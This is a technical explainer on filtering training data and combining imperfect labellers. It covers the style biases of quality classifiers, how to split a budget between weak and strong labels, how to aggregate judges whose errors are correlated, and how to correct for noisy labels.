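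Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by one percentage point if the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, if the urban share of the population was 14 points higher, or if home values were twice as high. These advantages tend to occur together, so the gap between a rich suburb and a poor rural county is larger than any single effect. Together, the factors in the model explained 14% of the variation between schools.

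Subject and style mattered much more for individual articles. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The reference texts were newspapers, Wikipedia and books, so a density ratio would reward roughly these features.

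The school data can't rule out the possibility that students in wealthier areas write better articles, perhaps because their schools can afford more teachers. However, Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality and found little agreement. Among more than 17,000 news articles, those from factually reliable and unreliable outlets had almost the same distribution of scores. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12. The essay question affected the scores far more than the grade did. A question about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are raised scores by 67 points over the baseline question, while a high rather than a low grade made a difference of about 8 points. The filter also scored prize-winning plays and poetry below fan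 fiction.

The school newspapers aren't a representative sample, since they all used the same website template, and little can be inferred about any one student from a postcode. The comparisons with other standards don't depend on the newspapers, so they are better evidence that the filter measures something other than quality.

### Copying one model's grades

FineWeb-Edu's filter is a small model trained to predict the grade that Llama-3-70B-Instruct would give a page, so it needs no trusted collection and its score isn't a density ratio. Every page in the training sample has its own grade, so no good pages are hidden among unlabelled ones. With enough examples, the small model's score approaches the average grade for pages of that kind, which in the label model from the previous section is the target plus the source effect.

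Part of that source effect comes from the prompt, under which Llama awards each page up to five points, one at a time. A page earns the first point if it contains some basic information on an educational topic, and the third if it suits educational use and introduces ideas from the school curriculum. The criteria also cover style. The description of a two-point page mentions disorganised presentation and incoherent writing, and a four-point page needs a clear and consistent style. The fourth and fifth points also require material no harder than grade school, so an excellent explanation of university physics should get no more than three. Some of the filter's response to style therefore comes from criteria its makers chose, though Llama's scores may also reflect biases that don't come from the prompt.

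The small model loses more information when it copies the grades. The F1 of 82% mentioned earlier is for the decision to keep or discard a page, and the model is less accurate on the exact grade. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) cites an average F1 across the grades of 0.50 for the original filter and reports 0.48 for its own Arabic version, which used 100,000 graded pages. The original is built on an embedding model that takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so it may never process most of a long article.

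Other teams have reused both the recipe and the prompt. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the prompt for other languages, adding only a mention of the language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses it for German. It also has its grader, a newer Llama model, rate 500,000 pages separately for coherence and for information value, and trains a small model on each set of ratings. These ratings let the builder see when smooth writing has raised a page's educational grade, though they don't add an independent source.

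The Wikipedia-style rewriting test from the first section shows how much the filter's score can depend on presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz told Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite texts while keeping every fact, adding none, and staying within about 10% of the original length. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's filter still rose by 0.3, and the mean scores from the other two filters tested rose by about 0.4.

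The pages that crossed the threshold of 3 matter most, because rewriting would get them into the training set. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report in their abstract that about 7% of pages crossed it under FineWeb-Edu's filter, but in the body of the paper they give 6% for that filter and just over 7% for another. Either figure is large for a filter that originally kept about 9% of its text. At a threshold of 4, about 1% still got through.

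In the study, rewriting a customer's review of a chocolate tea raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, although the page still taught readers nothing new. The rewrite changed "I" to "a user" and added a heading. A post inviting readers to reply with their own haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, while a description of a classroom exercise on binary code, which already scored 4.17, hardly changed. The tea review fits the pattern in the school newspapers, where first-person writing also lowered scores, even though the two filters learned from entirely different labels.

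To find out whether the problem came from the small model or from the grades it learned from, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared a Llama model's grades with human ones, which were 0.77 points lower, as the first section mentioned. The gap is probably smaller on the web at large, partly because the study chose pages whose scores were easy to shift by rewording. It also sampled those pages evenly across Llama's grades, although most web pages get low ones, so high grades were overrepresented. A page with an unusually high grade is more likely than others to have got it partly by mistake, so even an unbiased second judge would tend to grade it lower. The rewriting test measured only the small models' responses, not Llama's, so it is good evidence that the filters reward style but doesn't show how much of that they learned from Llama.

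### If the filtered text trains better models

Most of these problems matter less to builders who filter web text to train better language models, because the models do improve. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that training on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. In DCLM's comparison of methods on models with 1.4 billion parameters, the fastText filter raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 30.2. A builder with trillions of words to choose from can lose most of the good pages, as long as the remaining pages are better on average. When the two-feature filter kept the top 10%, it lost most of the good pages, but those it kept were better on average.

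Not every filter of this kind helps. In the same comparison, Li and colleagues tried a linear classifier on document embeddings, which is close to the standard recipe, and the resulting model scored 27.2, slightly below the one with no quality classifier. Their larger model trained with Wikipedia as the reference scored 35.7, while one trained on RefinedWeb, a public dataset cleaned mainly with simple rules, scored 36.9. The comparison between the larger models isn't controlled, because they started from differently prepared text, but a builder still can't assume that any respectable collection will work.

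The benchmarks also probably favour filters that select school-like text, because MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses benchmark examples themselves as the reference. It ranks a sample of pages by their similarity to the examples, trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10%, and applies it to the whole crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues interpret the results as a gain on the chosen benchmark with some loss of generality. In their own experiments, no trusted collection was best on every benchmark. Better exam scores are weak evidence that a model can still understand informal writing or rural slang, and hardly anyone tests for that.

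DCLM found that people's judgements of web pages didn't predict which text would help train a language model. Sixteen graduate students and professors in AI, who knew which tasks the models would be tested on, rated 499 pages as good or bad for training, with three ratings per page. Li and colleagues then checked how well various filters agreed with the majority. The filter that agreed best prompted a language model to judge whether a page would be helpful. It ranked a good page above a bad one about 82% of the time, but the model trained on its selections scored only about 28.5 on CORE. Several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31, although the best and worst of the fastText filters both agreed with the raters only about 73% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of pages.

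This result partly supports the builders. If the goal is a higher benchmark score, the right way to judge a filter is to train a model on the pages it keeps and test that model, and a low opinion of those pages matters little. But the result also means that a better model is no evidence that the filter detects informative or educational text, and people who reuse a dataset labelled "educational" may be relying on that description. Someone filtering summaries for faithfulness can't use the builders' answer at all, because each reader depends on a particular summary. An unfaithful summary that reads like an encyclopaedia is worse for that reader than no summary, even if summaries have improved on average.

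## Stretching a few good labels with cheaper ones

Someone building a filter on a fixed budget can buy a few careful labels or many rough ones. For the summary filter, an expert might compare each summary with its source line by line, or a small language model might produce rough labels for a fraction of the price. The best choice depends on the size of the budget and is often a mix of the two.

### How to split a labelling budget

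Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off on standard yes-or-no language tasks, such as science questions and reading comprehension. The weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the good ones were the datasets' own answers. They priced a weak label at a tenth of a good one. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels and then on good labels for different examples, and tried many ways of splitting each budget between the two.

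Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend a labeling budget depended on its size. Weak labels alone were best when the budget could buy at most 64 good labels, and a mix of weak and good labels was best when it could buy 256 to 512. From about 1,024, it was best to buy only good labels.

Sixty-four good labels are too few for the model to learn the task, but it can learn roughly what to do from 640 weak ones despite their errors. Once it has learned most of what it can from weak labels, adding more helps little, and the rest of the money is better spent on good labels. A builder who can afford a thousand good labels can train the model almost fully without weak ones.

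Mallen and Belrose also give the best accuracy at each budget for three of the tasks:

| Budget (in good labels) | Accuracy | Weak share of labels in the best mix | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 63% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% |

The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of the money spent. At a budget of 257, the best mix had roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. At 1,025, 30% of the labels were weak, but they took only about 4% of the money, so this row barely conflicts with the five-task result that weak labels are no longer worth buying at that budget.

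As the last column shows, putting only two labelled examples in the model's prompt during training raised accuracy by up to 5 points, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were correct.

If an expert label for a summary cost $5 and a cheap one 50 cents, the study's figures would mean buying only cheap labels for budgets up to $320, a mix between about $1,300 and $2,600, and only expert labels from about $5,000. These amounts are rough, partly because they depend on the model being trained. On the academic test MMLU, 256 or 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's existing ability, but they brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten. Stronger models probably need the mix only at smaller budgets, if at all. But filters are often small models, which benefit most from cheap labels.

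The study's weak labels were also unusually good substitutes for real ones. The small model that produced them had been trained on 8,000 correct labels, which the budgets don't count, so it had learned the right target, if imperfectly. A weak model judging summaries may instead have learned to reward fluent prose. The tasks were standard ones that resemble material in the models' original training data. Mallen and Belrose note that their benchmarks aren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, so a filter that must almost never accept a bad output could need a different mix of weak and correct labels.

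### When a model outdoes its labels

Cheap labels can be more useful than their accuracy suggests, because a strong model trained on them may become more accurate than the model that wrote them. Burns and colleagues showed this in 2023 and called it *weak-to-strong generalisation*. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. The strong model had probably already learned most of what the task requires, so even unreliable labels could indicate which of its abilities to use.

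The gain disappears if the strong model learns the labeller's mistakes as well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality that expresses this:

student's error ≤ labeller's error − (misfit − ε)

The student is the strong model, and the *misfit* is how far its predictions differ from the labels it trained on. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the inequality guarantees no improvement. The residual ε matters too, because a student can disagree with its labels by making new mistakes. Proofs that ε is small often assume that the student can represent the correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that theories of this kind often don't guarantee that ordinary training will find the better solution.

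Stopping training early can make the student less likely to copy the labeller's errors, because it has less time to learn them. Mallen and Belrose used held-out labels to decide when to stop. Early stopping helps less when the errors follow a simple pattern, since the student may learn the pattern early.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied errors of this kind. In their example, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a weak labeller doesn't fully separate the animal from the background. In their mathematical model, the labeller learns from a labelled set that includes some atypical examples, such as cows on sand, and then labels a larger pool for the student. If the pool has the same share of atypical examples as the labelled set, the student beats the labeller once it has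 enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may never beat the labeller, however many weak labels it gets, and its gain over the labeller tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

The outputs that the cheap judge labels should resemble those it learned from. A judge trained mainly on news summaries may label medical ones poorly. When Liu and colleagues couldn't match the two sets, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about. This improved results on several image datasets with ten pairs of models, though those datasets have much more obvious shortcuts than most collections of summaries.

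Accuracy is an incomplete guide to choosing a cheap labeller. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues this for a simplified kind of student that can reproduce only some of its labellers' errors. The errors it can't reproduce do no harm, so the best labeller for one student may not be the best for another. Choosing a labeller therefore requires some good labels, because knowing the labellers' accuracies, and even how much their errors overlap, isn't enough.

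### Rating judges by how often they agree

A builder who has several cheap judges but no good labels can still try to work out which judges to trust. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It begins by guessing each label, for example by majority vote. It then counts how often each judge disagrees with those guesses, recalculates the probability of each label with more weight on the judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

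*Data programming*, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to rules instead of people. An expert writes many short programs that each vote on an output or abstain. One program might mark a summary as unfaithful if it contains a number that doesn't appear in the source. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is and combines the votes into a probability, which becomes the training label.

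Agreement alone can reveal how accurate judges are. Suppose that half the summaries are faithful and that three judges, A, B and C, are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Each judge is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Their values of J, the index from the first section, are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The *agreement score* of two judges is the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree.

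Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement score equals the product of their J values:

A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

A and C: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

B and C: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The builder can measure these three scores without knowing which summaries are faithful. Multiplying the two scores that involve A and dividing by the third cancels the other judges' J values:

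(A's J)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's J is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The scores would be the same if the three accuracies were instead 10%, 20% and 30%, so the builder has to assume that most judges do better than chance.

Now suppose B and C share some of their errors, perhaps because both accept any summary that quotes its source. Their accuracies stay the same, but they are both wrong on 15% of summaries instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement score rises from 0.24 to 0.60, and the calculation gives badly wrong results.

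| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

A, the most accurate judge, now appears to be the least accurate. If the builder weights the votes by these estimates, B outvotes A and C together, so the combined verdict is always B's and is right 80% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and A alone 90%.

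With three judges, the votes can't reveal the mistake, because some set of three accuracies will fit the three scores almost whatever the judges do. Four judges give six scores for four unknown accuracies, so a pair with shared errors may show up as a poor fit. But this check fails if every judge shares the same bias. If they all detect fluency and otherwise err independently, the scores fit perfectly, even though the method has measured how accurately each judge detects fluency rather than quality.

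### Weaver

Weaver, introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), applies this approach to language models that check answers. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and Weaver used 33 judges to find a correct answer among the attempts. Some judges were prompted language models, and others were *reward models*, which score responses for quality.

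Weaver puts all the scores on the same scale and turns them into accept or reject votes. It drops judges that accept or reject almost everything, unless right answers are themselves very common or very rare. For each remaining judge, it estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. It chooses the rates that best reproduce how often each judge accepts an answer and how often each pair votes the same way, assuming that errors are independent. Finally, it combines the votes into a probability that each answer is right and picks the answer with the highest probability.

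A small labelled set, usually covering 5 to 10 questions, provides the share of correct answers and the cutoff for turning scores into votes. Estimating everything else from unlabelled votes avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from learning the judges' weights from too few labels. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned the weights from labels alone, using labels for only 1% of the data instead of all of it lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

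These are the averages over four sets of maths, science and general academic questions:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 68.4% |
| Most common answer of 100 | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

The labelled set matters more than its size suggests. Weaver reached 79.0% with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 instead of one chosen from labels. One of the paper's tables shows 84.5% with labels for 1% of the data, 87.5% with 5%, and no gain beyond that. Another table shows 87.5% at 1%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets, which requires labels that a builder starting on a new task wouldn't have.

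A few questions also yield more labels in maths than in summarisation. Knowing the right answer to a maths question can be enough to label all 100 attempts at it, but each summary needs its own check against the source.

Running dozens of judges on every output takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined probability from the question and answer. This small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. It used 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) per question instead of 35.35, which is 97% less, although the paper reports 99.97%. The small model may be the most useful part for people building filters, but it can also learn any errors the judges share.

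In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) used Weaver to check whether computer-generated room plans and posters match a written description. They had GPT-5.4 write small checking programs instead of asking language models for verdicts, and a person labelled about ten layouts per description. With so few labels, Weaver generally beat majority voting and the other ways of combining the programs.

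The method failed at first because dropping programs that nearly always gave the same verdict left too many bad ones in the pool. So Zhang and colleagues also tested each program on the labelled layouts and kept only those that did well by at least one measure. The votes on unlabelled layouts were useful only after this check against good labels.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language-model judges make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task is similar to checking a summary against its source. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

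If the nine judges had erred independently, with the same individual error rates, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

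All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, but 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had erred independently. Using models from different developers didn't ensure independence, since the models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly.

Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which human annotators disagreed. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a separate set of questions with fixed answers.

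The Dawid-Skene method didn't help much. It scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below the majority vote, and gained at most 0.8 points on the other three. On those three datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but finding that judge takes good labels. 200 good labels are enough to rule out poor judges but not to rank close ones, because an accuracy near 80% measured on them has a margin of error of about 6 points.

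Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes.

Adding weaker judges can make a panel's votes more independent. The errors of small open models correlated at only 0.07 with those of frontier models, and adding five small models to a panel of six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%) because the extra independence didn't fully make up for the weaker judges. On a harder set of safety questions, it was the most accurate panel, at 71.3%.

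Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share, which can't be detected from the votes alone. They also tested whether such a set could be used to pick the best voting rule for a new dataset. With 100 labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets, their procedure chose plain majority voting every time. Good labels are probably more useful for deciding which judges to include than for finding a better voting rule.

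### Which outputs to label first

A builder who can afford only a few hundred good labels might try to use them where they will improve the model most. In *uncertainty sampling*, the builder first trains the model on cheap labels, then buys good labels for the outputs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

Mallen and Belrose found only slight evidence that uncertainty sampling beats choosing examples at random. At a budget of 257 good labels, uncertainty sampling reached 79% accuracy and random choice reached 77%, but repeat runs varied by one or two points. The two methods tied at 1,025 and 4,097. They also tied at the two smallest budgets, but there the best plan bought no good labels, so there were no examples to choose. Uncertainty sampling also makes the experts wait until the first stage of training is over before they can start.

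Disagreement between judges is another sign of uncertainty. In Kohli's data, the panel's verdict was wrong on 37% of the pairs the judges disagreed about and on 9% of those they agreed about. Experts who checked only the disputed pairs would have to label 681 pairs and would find about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 errors, on which the judges were unanimous, would stay in the training data. A filter is most likely to learn these unanimous errors, so some of the expert labels should go to pairs the judges agree about.

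The choice should be different when failures are rare. Mallen and Belrose drew their examples from pools with equal numbers of each answer, but a good summariser might produce only 200 unfaithful summaries in 10,000. If an expert checks 400 of those summaries at random, about 8 will be unfaithful, which is hardly enough to train on.

Suppose a cheap judge flags 800 of the 10,000 summaries, including 120 of the unfaithful ones. If the expert checks 200 flagged summaries and 200 unflagged ones, about 32 will be unfaithful, four times as many as before. The injury filter's builders also had people write examples meant to fool it.

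Oversampling flagged summaries makes the labelled set unrepresentative of the whole collection. In this example, 8% of the labelled summaries are unfaithful, compared with 2% of the collection, so a model trained directly on the labels will overestimate the risk. The builder can correct this by weighting each label by the number of summaries it represents, which is 4 for each flagged summary the expert checked and 46 for each unflagged one.

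Only about two of the 32 unfaithful summaries will come from the unflagged group. Using all 400 labels on flagged summaries would turn up about 60 failures, but the cheap judge had already caught all of those, and the filter would have no examples of the 80 failures the judge missed.

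## Training on noisy labels: which errors average out and which are learned

If a labeller makes mistakes at random, a filter trained on enough labels still ranks outputs in the right order, although its threshold may need adjusting. Mistakes that depend on an output's content do more damage, because the filter learns them as if they were part of the target.

### What a filter learns from random errors

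Suppose a labeller marks bad outputs as good at a rate a and good outputs as bad at a rate b, and nothing else about an output affects either rate. Take a kind of summary that is faithful with probability p. One of these summaries gets the label "good" if it is faithful and the labeller is right, which has probability (1 − b)p, or if it is unfaithful and the labeller is wrong, which has probability a(1 − p). Adding the two gives

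observed probability = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

A filter trained on plenty of labels learns this observed probability instead of p. As long as a + b is below 1, the observed probability rises with p, so the filter ranks summaries correctly. The multiplier 1 − a − b is the labeller's J, the index from the first section.

A builder who keeps a fixed top fraction of the data can therefore ignore random label errors, except that they increase the number of labels needed. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point about classifying particles in astronomy, where the best scoring function can be learned directly from noisy labels and only the threshold is hard to find.

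The threshold can be far from the correct value. Suppose a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, as with a labeller who rejects anything doubtful. The observed probability is then 0.05 + 0.65p.

| True probability of being faithful | Observed probability | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | Keep | Keep |
| 80% | 0.57 | Keep | Keep |
| 65% | 0.47 | Discard | Keep |
| 55% | 0.41 | Discard | Keep |
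| 40% | 0.31 | Discard | Discard |
| 0% | 0.05 | Discard | Discard |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter discards every summary whose true probability of being faithful is below 69%, because the observed probability reaches 0.5 only when p = 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. Random errors alone therefore make it reject some summaries that are more likely faithful than not. A stricter threshold of 0.75 would discard everything, since even a certainly faithful summary scores only 0.70.

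The shift depends on the difference between the two error rates. With the rates swapped, the same threshold would keep anything above 31%. If the rates are equal, a threshold of 0.5 still corresponds to 50%, but other thresholds shift.

### The cost in labels

Random errors also increase the number of labels needed to train the filter. Suppose both error rates equal r, and the builder wants to determine whether a kind of summary is faithful more than half the time, when the true rate is 60%. With perfect labels, the gap to detect is 10 percentage points. Random errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2r. At r = 0.2 the observed rate is 56%, a gap of 6 points, and at r = 0.4 it is 52%, a gap of 2 points. Because the uncertainty of an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, detecting the 2-point gap takes 25 times as many labels as detecting the 10-point gap.

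| Error rate r | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones: 1 / (1 − 2r)² |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |

These rough multiples agree with the worst-case bounds that *Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved for learning from noisy labels, but an easy task may behave differently. When the two error rates are unequal, replacing 2r with a + b gives a similar estimate. By that estimate, training needs about 2.4 times as many labels from the cautious labeller as it would from a perfect one.

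The formula also helps decide whether to label each output more than once. A majority vote of three independent labels with 20% error is wrong 10.4% of the time. Since each output needs three labels, voting takes 4.8 times as many labels in total as perfect labelling would, compared with 2.8 times for labelling more outputs once each. If unlabelled outputs are plentiful and the errors are random, it's better to spend the money on labelling new outputs.

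### Correcting for known error rates

The simplest correction is to move the threshold. For the cautious labeller, a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to an observed probability of 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the threshold should be 0.375.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to build the correction into training. A model learns by reducing a penalty, or *loss*, for scores that don't fit the labels. Write L_good for the penalty if an output is truly good and L_bad for the penalty if it is truly bad. Ordinary training uses L_good for every output labelled good and L_bad for every output labelled bad. The corrected loss mixes them:

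labelled good: ((1 − a) × L_good − b × L_bad) / (1 − a − b)

labelled bad: ((1 − b) × L_bad − a × L_good) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, an output labelled good receives a penalty of 1.46 × L_good − 0.46 × L_bad, and one labelled bad receives 1.08 × L_bad − 0.08 × L_good. A truly good output receives the first penalty 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. On average, the L_bad terms cancel and L_good remains, as if the labels had been perfect. Likewise, for a truly bad output, the L_good terms cancel and L_bad remains. A filter trained this way therefore estimates p itself and can use a threshold of 0.5.

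The correction works only on average. As a + b approaches 1, the division produces very large weights, and a few labels can strongly affect the training. On an artificial dataset, the two methods that Natarajan and colleagues propose still reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. Their second method multiplies the ordinary penalties by a different weight for each label. In the example, the weights are 0.625 for outputs labelled good and 0.375 for those labelled bad. The builder has only one number to choose, but can't choose it by maximising agreement with noisy held-out labels, because that leads back to equal weights and the shifted threshold.

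All these corrections need the error rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in applying them. The direct way to estimate the rates is to have an expert check a random sample. Suppose the expert checks 200 summaries and finds 140 faithful ones, 42 of which the labeller had marked as bad, and 60 unfaithful ones, 3 of which the labeller had marked as good. The estimates are b = 42 / 140 = 0.30 and a = 3 / 60 = 0.05. They are imprecise, since the true value of a could plausibly be from 2% to 14%. Still, the estimated threshold has a margin of error of only about ±0.05. If the true rates are 0.05 and 0.30, the filter's cutoff will fall at a true probability between 42% and 58%, which is much better than the uncorrected 69%.

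Checking only the rejections may be enough. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used a rule-based checker of maths answers that rarely accepts a wrong answer. They sent a random share of its rejections to a small language model and scaled up the number the model overturned to estimate the total number of wrong rejections. If the checker accepts 700 answers and rejects 300, and the model overturns 6 of 30 sampled rejections, then about 60 of the 300 rejections are wrong. The estimated share of correct answers that the checker rejects is 60 / (700 + 60), or about 8%. This assumes that the 700 accepted answers are correct and that the model is right about the rejections it checks.

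### Finding the wrong labels

*Confident learning* tries to find the individual mistakes without any clean labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method, which takes five steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and score the rest, rotating the parts until every output has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
2. For all outputs labelled good, average the predicted probability of "good". This average is the cutoff for "good". Do the same for "bad".
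3. Flag each output labelled bad whose predicted probability of "good" reaches the cutoff for "good", and the reverse. If an output reaches both cutoffs, go by the higher probability.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
5. Remove the suspect labels and retrain, giving more weight to the kind of output that lost more examples.

Suppose the cautious labeller labels the 10,000 summaries from the first section, and the model separates faithful from unfaithful summaries perfectly. The labeller marks 2,100 of the 7,000 faithful summaries as bad and 150 of the 3,000 unfaithful ones as good. The model gives faithful summaries a score of 0.70 and unfaithful ones 0.05. The average score among summaries labelled good is 0.68. All 2,100 faithful summaries labelled bad score above that, so the method flags them. It also flags the 150 unfaithful summaries labelled good.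 A rule that flagged a label only when the model gave the opposite label at least 90% probability would have missed the 2,100, since no summary scores above 0.70.

On real summaries, the method can also remove correct labels to which the model assigns low probability. If most unfaithful summaries are long, the model may have learned to reject long summaries, and the correct labels on the few short unfaithful ones will then look like mistakes. Removing them would delete the examples that could have taught the model not to rely on length.

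Relabelling the disputed outputs is safer, because someone checks each label before discarding it. In the example, an expert would have to check 2,250 summaries instead of 10,000. The result depends on which disputes the builder sends for review and on who reviews them. Rechecking only the rejections can correct wrong rejections but will leave every wrong acceptance in place. The reviewer must be more accurate than the first labeller or at least make different mistakes.

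### Errors that depend on the output

Suppose the labeller still marks 30% of faithful summaries as bad, but only because long ones are tiring to check. Half the faithful summaries are long, and the labeller rejects 60% of those and none of the short ones. The rate a is 0.05 throughout. The overall rates haven't changed, but the formula now gives a different line for each length:

short: observed probability = 0.05 + 0.95p

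long: observed probability = 0.05 + 0.35p

One kind of short summary is faithful half the time and scores 0.53, while one kind of long summary is faithful 90% of the time and scores only 0.37. Because the less faithful kind scores higher, any single threshold that keeps the long summaries also keeps the short ones.

| Summaries | Kept at a threshold of 0.5 | Kept at the "corrected" threshold of 0.375 |
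|---|---|---|
| Short | If at least 47% likely to be faithful | If at least 34% likely |
| Long | Never | If at least 93% likely |

Confident learning fails here too. With the same perfectly discerning model, short faithful summaries score 1.0 and long ones 0.40, while the cutoff for "good" is 0.81. The 2,100 long faithful summaries labelled bad all fall well below it, so the method finds none of the wrong rejections. Northcutt and colleagues state that the method assumes the chance of a mistake depends only on an output's true class, and that assumption is false here.

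More labels don't help either, since they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probabilities. Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the best decision based on the noisy labels differs from the best decision based on the truth, no method that uses only the noisy labels can be sure of avoiding the error. When the two decisions agree, ignoring the noise is close to the best any method can guarantee. Their result also covers the cautious labeller, for whom the two decisions differ when the probability is between 50% and 69%, but estimating two numbers is enough to correct that case.

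A builder who knows that error rates depend on summary length can estimate them separately for short and long summaries, but this requires an expert-labeled sample of each. The approach becomes impractical if the rates depend on a dozen features, most of them unnoticed. Cai and colleagues also tested their corrections on errors that varied with the content and still saw improvements, so correcting for the average error rate can be worthwhile even though it leaves the rest of the bias in place.

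### Reasoning steps labelled by what follows them

Automatic labels for steps in mathematical reasoning contain systematic errors that look random. A *process reward model* scores each step of a worked solution instead of just the final answer. Human labels for steps are expensive because annotators have to follow the mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with an automatic test. They cut a solution off after the step, had a language model complete it several times, and compared the final answers with the answer key. The *hard* label marks a step as good if any completion was right, and the *soft* label is the share of completions that were right.

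Hard labels based on four completions were 86% accurate when checked against 160 steps labelled by hand. The labels in the training data were probably less accurate. The check used a 70-billion-parameter model on fairly easy school problems, while a 7-billion-parameter model with eight completions produced the training labels. The larger model had also trained on the test questions, and a version that hadn't seen them did markedly worse.

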